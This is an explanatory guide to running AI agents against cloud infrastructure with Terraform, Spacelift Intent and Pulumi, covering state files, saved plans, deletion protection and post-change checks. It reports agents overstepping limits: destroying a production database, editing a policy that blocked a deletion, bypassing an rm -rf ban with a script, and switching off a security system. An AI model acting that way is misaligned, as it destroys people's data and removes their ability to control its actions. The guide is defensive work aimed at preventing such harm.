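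According to Spacelift's *Intent policy*, the policy check receives a resource's current and proposed settings, so a rule could block any change that makes a database publicly accessible. Spacelift's *Working with projects* adds that only one session can work on a project at a time, and that Intent won't delete a resource that another one in the project depends on. By default, the assistant also asks for confirmation before deleting.

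The same page gives an example in which a policy blocks a deletion, and the user has the assistant change the policy and try again. An agent with enough permission could therefore lift its own restrictions. Spacelift lets teams assign policy writing and resource changes to separate roles, and any team that relies on the policies should do so.

A team can later move its resources into files. Spacelift's *Intent to IaC* explains that Intent generates the configuration and can transfer the state with it. After a transfer, the first run should show no changes, and the Intent project becomes read-only so that two systems don't manage the same resources. Without the transfer, the first plan would propose creating everything again. The web interface transfers the state by default, but someone working through an agent has to ask for it.

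Intent began in early access. By July 2026, Spacelift described it as always available through MCP, although the web interface still listed it under "Try New Features".

Pulumi has a similar command, `pulumi do`, which can create a bucket from the terminal without a program. Since August it has tracked the resources it creates, and Pulumi has added `pulumi state promote` to move them into an ordinary project (Pulumi, 2026). Pulumi labels `pulumi do` a research preview.

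Spacelift and Pulumi both still recommend infrastructure as code for production. Spacelift presents Intent as a tool for prototypes, incidents and resources that nobody has imported, and Pulumi presents `pulumi do` as a tool for one-off jobs. Both companies also sell services for infrastructure as code, so this advice does little harm to their business. The advice still makes sense, because a history of operations shows what an agent did but doesn't let colleagues review a proposed change beforehand.

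### Raising the database's storage during an outage

Suppose the `orders` database fills its 20 GB disk during a sale and stops accepting orders. The agent wants to enlarge the disk to 100 GB. Through the file, it changes `allocated_storage` to 100 and runs a plan. Calling AWS directly, it runs:

```
aws rds modify-db-instance \
  --db-instance-identifier the-database-identifier \
  --allocated-storage 100 --apply-immediately
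```

| Route | What someone can preview | Where the change is recorded | What the next apply does |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | The plan, with any other unapplied changes | Git, the state file and AWS's audit log | Nothing |
| Direct call | Only the command | AWS's audit log and the agent's conversation | Tries to shrink the disk to 20 GB |
| Direct call, then file | The command, and later the edit | AWS's audit log, then Git | Nothing once the edit is in the file; until then, tries to shrink the disk |

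If the agent edits the file, the block also needs `apply_immediately = true`. Otherwise the disk isn't enlarged until the weekly maintenance window, and the shop stays closed until then even though the agent sees a successful apply.

If an agent enlarges a disk through a direct call but doesn't update the file, the next apply will try to shrink the disk. This doesn't endanger the data, because AWS doesn't let customers shrink disks and should reject the request. But applies will keep failing until someone corrects the file, and the colleague who sees the error may know nothing about the outage.

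Intent wouldn't avoid this problem. The shop's Terraform already manages the database, so the agent would first have to import the database into an Intent project. Intent would then record the new size in its own state, but `main.tf` would still specify 20 GB.

For this task, the direct call followed by a file edit is best if the normal review takes longer than a few minutes. The change deletes nothing, and the shop loses orders every minute it waits. A person should still confirm the new size before the agent runs the command, because AWS can't shrink the disk again and an extra zero would mean paying for a terabyte. The agent should then pause the pipeline's applies, check the new size at AWS and open a pull request that gives the reason for the change. A plan from that branch should show no difference in the database's storage. If the shop can review and apply an urgent edit within a few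 minutes, the file is the better route even during an outage, because it leaves no period in which someone else's apply can undo the repair.

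## Checks that compare the description with the live system

Most of the mistakes described so far leave a mismatch between the configuration (C), the state file (S) and the live resources (L). Each check reads only some of these, so a clean result rules out some errors but not others.

### Before the change

Suppose the shop's 12 resources are in one state file and an agent is about to enlarge the web server. It can run these commands first, since none of them changes anything in the cloud:

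```
aws sts get-caller-identity --query Account --output text
terraform workspace show
terraform state list | wc -l
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show tfplan
```

If everything looks right, it runs `terraform apply tfplan`.

| Check | What it reads | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and workspace | Only the login and the selected workspace | A production login during a test | The wrong state file in the right account |
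| Number of resources in the state | S | An empty state file, or one from a much larger or smaller project | A wrong file of about the right length |
| Reading the plan | C, S and the live resources that S lists | Creations and destructions that nobody asked for | Live resources that S doesn't list |
| Applying the saved plan | S again, just before the apply | Changes to S since the plan | Edits to C and changes to L since the plan |

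Recent models can still confuse two environments. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. The account command can also show the wrong account, because Terraform may use a different login from the `aws` command line. A firmer check is `allowed_account_ids`, a list of the accounts that Terraform may use. HashiCorp documents this setting for the storage that holds the state file, and says it is meant to prevent the destruction of a live environment. The AWS plug-in has a setting of the same name for the resources themselves.

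Before running the plan, the agent should write down what it expects, which here is one change, no creations and no destructions. An unexpected creation can come from a missing binding or a login for another account. According to HashiCorp, it can also happen because some cloud APIs return "not found" when the login lacks permission to read a resource. A team that reduces an agent's permissions for safety could cause this, so it should restrict writing and deleting but leave read access broad.

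Before destroying a resource, the agent has to check its identifier as well as its address. At DataTalks.Club, the duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals and had the same addresses, so a list of addresses would have looked right under either state file. After the archive arrived, an ordinary plan would also have looked safe, because the state included the platform again and Terraform would have proposed creating only the new site. Only a destroy plan would have shown the danger, because it would have listed the identifiers of production resources, and far more resources than the few remaining duplicates Claude was trying to delete.

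Unless the plan is saved, a later apply computes a new one. In a test by tekunabe (2024), Terraform ends an unsaved plan with a note that it "can't guarantee to take exactly these actions". According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform carries out a saved plan without asking for confirmation because it treats passing the file as approval, so a harness that blocks only `-auto-approve` will let `terraform apply tfplan` through. An agent could also save a new plan under the same name after a person has read the old one, so the pipeline should keep the reviewed file or its checksum.

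A saved plan also contains a copy of the configuration. If the agent edits `main.tf` after saving the plan and then applies that plan, the apply succeeds but leaves out the new edit. HashiCorp warns that the plan file can also contain passwords in plain text, so it doesn't belong in Git.

### Lineage, serial and remote state

Every state file has a lineage and a serial, which help Terraform tell versions apart. The lineage is an identifier that Terraform assigns when it first creates the state and keeps from then on. The serial is a number that rises with each new version. A saved plan includes both, as the reply to kansberry in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains, and Terraform will not apply the plan unless both match the latest state. The serial differs if someone has changed the state since the plan was made, and the lineage differs if the state has a separate history.

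`terraform state push`, which uploads a state file, makes similar comparisons. It rejects a file that has a different lineage or a lower serial than the state it would replace, according to HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*. The `-force` option turns off both checks.

Neither check stops someone from overwriting a local state file. Claude overwrote `terraform.tfstate` by unpacking the archive, without running a Terraform command, so the next command found one valid state file and had nothing to compare it with. If Grigorev had saved a destroy plan before the archive arrived, Terraform should have refused to apply it afterwards, because the new laptop's state had begun empty and would have had its own lineage. But `terraform destroy` made a new plan from the unpacked file.

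An agent can make the comparison itself by recording both fields at the start of a task and reading them again before it deletes anything:

```
terraform state pull | jq -r '.lineage, .serial'
```

During normal work, the state file's lineage stays the same and its serial number never decreases. A check of these two values reads only the state file (S), so it catches a swapped file but not a change to the live resources.

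Keeping the state in shared storage removes most of the risk, because Terraform reads it from there and ignores a `terraform.tfstate` that someone unpacks into the folder. With an AWS storage bucket, however, locking is off until the team sets `use_lockfile = true`, and HashiCorp strongly recommends turning on versioning so the team can recover an earlier state file. AWS's *Backend best practices* also recommends automatic backups. Terraform never deletes the state file of the default workspace, so an agent working there doesn't need permission to delete it.

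Locking wouldn't have helped at DataTalks.Club, where the harmful command was the only one running. Versioning can restore the record of a deleted database, but not the database itself. Shared state also gives the bindings to production resources to every machine that uses the configuration, so a careless `terraform destroy` is just as harmful from a new laptop as from the old one.

### Protections against deletion

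Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting stops protecting a resource once someone deletes the resource's block from the configuration because, as HashiCorp explains, Terraform doesn't record the setting in the state. The setting also doesn't prevent deletion through an `aws` command or the console.

The reply to nurhun in *Prevent_destroy with apply* concludes that the only sure protection is a policy in an external system, since anyone who can edit the configuration can also edit `prevent_destroy`. One such policy is a program in the pipeline that reads each saved plan and rejects any that would delete a database. It works even after someone removes the database's block from the configuration, because the plan still shows that the database will be deleted. The forum thread *Prevent_destroy should be able to be silent. Terraform modules need persistent resources* describes `prevent_destroy`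 as a special case of this kind of automatic check.

AWS deletion protection is a setting on the live database, so it applies whether a delete request comes from Terraform, the command line or the console. But it protects only that database. If Terraform runs a destroy, AWS refuses to delete the database, but Terraform may already have deleted the web servers and load balancers. `prevent_destroy` stops the whole run at the planning step, before Terraform deletes anything, so it is worth using both.

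Keeping production in a separate account limits what any mistaken command can affect, but only if the agent's own login can't switch to that account. HashiCorp describes a common arrangement in which staging and production are in different AWS accounts and Terraform switches to the matching one when the user selects a workspace. With this arrangement, an agent that selects the production workspace by mistake gets production access automatically.

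Backups should be stored where the tool that might delete the database can't access them. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* makes the same argument based on the PocketOS incident. Customers can't count on the provider to keep its own copy.

### Which of Grigorev's measures would have stopped the deletion

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* and the later interview with Rootly list what Grigorev changed afterwards. Applied to the events of that evening, the measures would have worked at different points:

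| Measure | When it would have acted | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A separate Terraform project for the new site | First apply | No duplicates, since the new project's state should be empty |
| State file in an AWS bucket | First apply | No duplicates, since Terraform would have found the platform's bindings |
| Grigorev reads each plan and runs the commands himself | First apply and destroy | Stops either one, if he notices the unexpected resources |
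| `prevent_destroy` on the database | Destroy | Terraform rejects the whole run |
| Deletion protection at AWS | Destroy | The database survives, but much of the platform doesn't |
| Backups outside Terraform | Recovery | He doesn't depend on AWS finding a hidden snapshot |
| Nightly test of the backup | Recovery | A recent copy is ready to start |

Measures that act at the first apply would have helped most, because they would have prevented the duplicates that needed cleaning up. They don't make `terraform destroy` safer on other occasions.

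`prevent_destroy` would have stopped the run, but perhaps only briefly. The setting protects an address, and the duplicate database had the same address as the real one. Grigorev believed he was deleting duplicates, so he could have dismissed the error and removed the setting. Deletion protection has the same weakness if the configuration turns it on, because the duplicate gets it too. Either error helps only if it leads someone to check which database Terraform is about to delete.

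The nightly test restores the 2 a.m. backup as a new database, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. The job then stops the copy, so that Grigorev pays only for its storage, and deletes the previous night's copy. This is much better than assuming the backup works, though counting rows shows only that the database starts and the table is readable. Comparing the count with production would also reveal a partial copy. A deletion at 11 p.m. would still lose about 21 hours of coursework. The stopped copy also creates a new risk that an agent asked to cut costs will see it has no connections and delete it as unused.

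Grigorev kept everything in one AWS account because he works alone and didn't want the extra administration. This is reasonable for a small site with tested backups, but it means any agent with his login can reach production.

### After the change

Agents usually check their work without being reminded. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They rebuilt the system as it was when each agent first had a complete solution, ran the official test on it, and compared the result with the agent's own check.

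| Question | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| How often did the agent check its solution? | 99.5% |
| How often did it detect a wrong solution? | 61.4% |
| When its check found an error, how often was there one? | 92.7% |
| When its check found no error, how often was the solution right? | 51.5% |
| How often did it repair an error it had detected? | 49.4% |

The 51.5% is low partly because the tasks were hard. The averages imply that only about 31% of the first solutions were right, so a clean check did raise the odds that a solution was correct. If an agent were right 90% of the time before checking, a solution that passed equally good checks would be right about 95% of the time. The tasks weren't cloud operations, and the researchers used language models to decide what each check had found. The exact figures may therefore not carry over, but an agent should still trust a failed check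 more than a passed one.

For a request to delete the `orders` database, two checks together are much stronger than either alone. The agent can query AWS directly, which reads L, and run a second plan, which compares C, S and whatever live resources S lists:

```
aws rds describe-db-instances --region us-east-2 \
  --db-instance-identifier the-database-identifier
terraform plan -detailed-exitcode
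```

With `-detailed-exitcode`, the plan command returns 0 for no changes, 1 for an error and 2 for proposed changes. If nothing else is waiting to be applied, the results separate four outcomes:

| What the agent did | Query to AWS | Exit code |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the block and ran apply | Not found | 0 |
| Deleted the block but didn't run apply | Still running | 2 |
| Deleted the database with an `aws` command and left the block | Not found | 2 |
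| Removed the binding and the block | Still running | 0 |

As the last row shows, an exit code of 0 doesn't prove that a resource was deleted. In tekunabe's test, the code came with the message "No changes. Your infrastructure matches the configuration." This message is broader than what Terraform checked, because no plan covers a database without a binding.

The exit code of `terraform plan` is also easy to misread. Without `-detailed-exitcode`, a successful plan returns 0 whether or not it proposes changes. Agents often shorten the output with a pipe, as in `terraform plan -detailed-exitcode | tail -5`. The shell then normally returns the exit code of `tail`, which is 0 even if the plan failed. A plan can also show no changes because `-target` left resources out of the comparison or `-refresh=false` left out live changes.

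A direct query can also mislead if the agent runs it too soon or checks too little. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) distinguish a tool's response from its effect in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. A request can time out after the server has carried it out, a new value may not be visible yet, and an operation can finish only partly. They therefore let each check return "done", "not done" or "unknown". After "unknown", the agent waits and checks again, and it repeats the action only after "not done". For example, if a request to start a server times out, the agent should check whether the server exists before requesting another.

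The check has to cover everything the task required. After enlarging the database's disk, the agent should check the size and status, not just that the database exists, since it would exist even if the change had failed. The published procedure runs the check only when the response is ambiguous, so it would miss a partial change that the cloud reported as complete.

In a simulation, Mansoor and colleagues found that an agent using the method took fewer duplicate actions than a comparison agent and completed about as many tasks. But they had told the comparison agent to retry without checking, so the result doesn't show how much the method would help an agent that already checks.

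### Objections to these checks

A plan for a large system can be thousands of lines long, and a tired reviewer will approve it unread. A short program can pull out the deletions, including those that are part of a replacement:

```
terraform show -json tfplan | jq -r '.resource_changes[]
  | select(.change.actions | index("delete"))
  | "\(.address) \(.change.before.id)"'
```

This prints the address and identifier of each resource that the plan would delete. The pipeline should run it, because the agent's summary could repeat the agent's mistake. HashiCorp also advises splitting large configurations into smaller ones, which shortens each plan and limits which resources one destroy can delete. Neither measure replaces reading the plan, because the filter doesn't show an update that opens a database to the internet, and shorter output can hide useful evidence. IBM notes that Terraform 1.2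 changed how it reports changes made outside Terraform because the reports had become excessive for large configurations.

The other objection is that an agent can switch the protections off. Grigorev concedes that one command can remove deletion protection, but says the protection adds friction. He also repeats a story from Twitter about a coding agent that wasn't allowed to run `rm -rf`, so it wrote a Python script to delete the files instead. The story is second-hand, but InfraBench recorded agents switching off a security system to get past an installer bug, so the concern is realistic.

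Deletion protection still helps somewhat against honest mistakes, because an agent has to turn it off in a separate, explicit step, which the harness can stop and the audit log will record. For anything the shop must not lose, the agent's permissions have to prevent deletion. AWS has a separate permission for deleting databases, so an agent without it can't delete a database even after turning off the protection. But the pipeline's login may have that permission, so an agent that can merge its own edits could delete the database by removing its block from the code. The shop therefore also needs the policy that rejects such plans, kept where the agent can't edit it.
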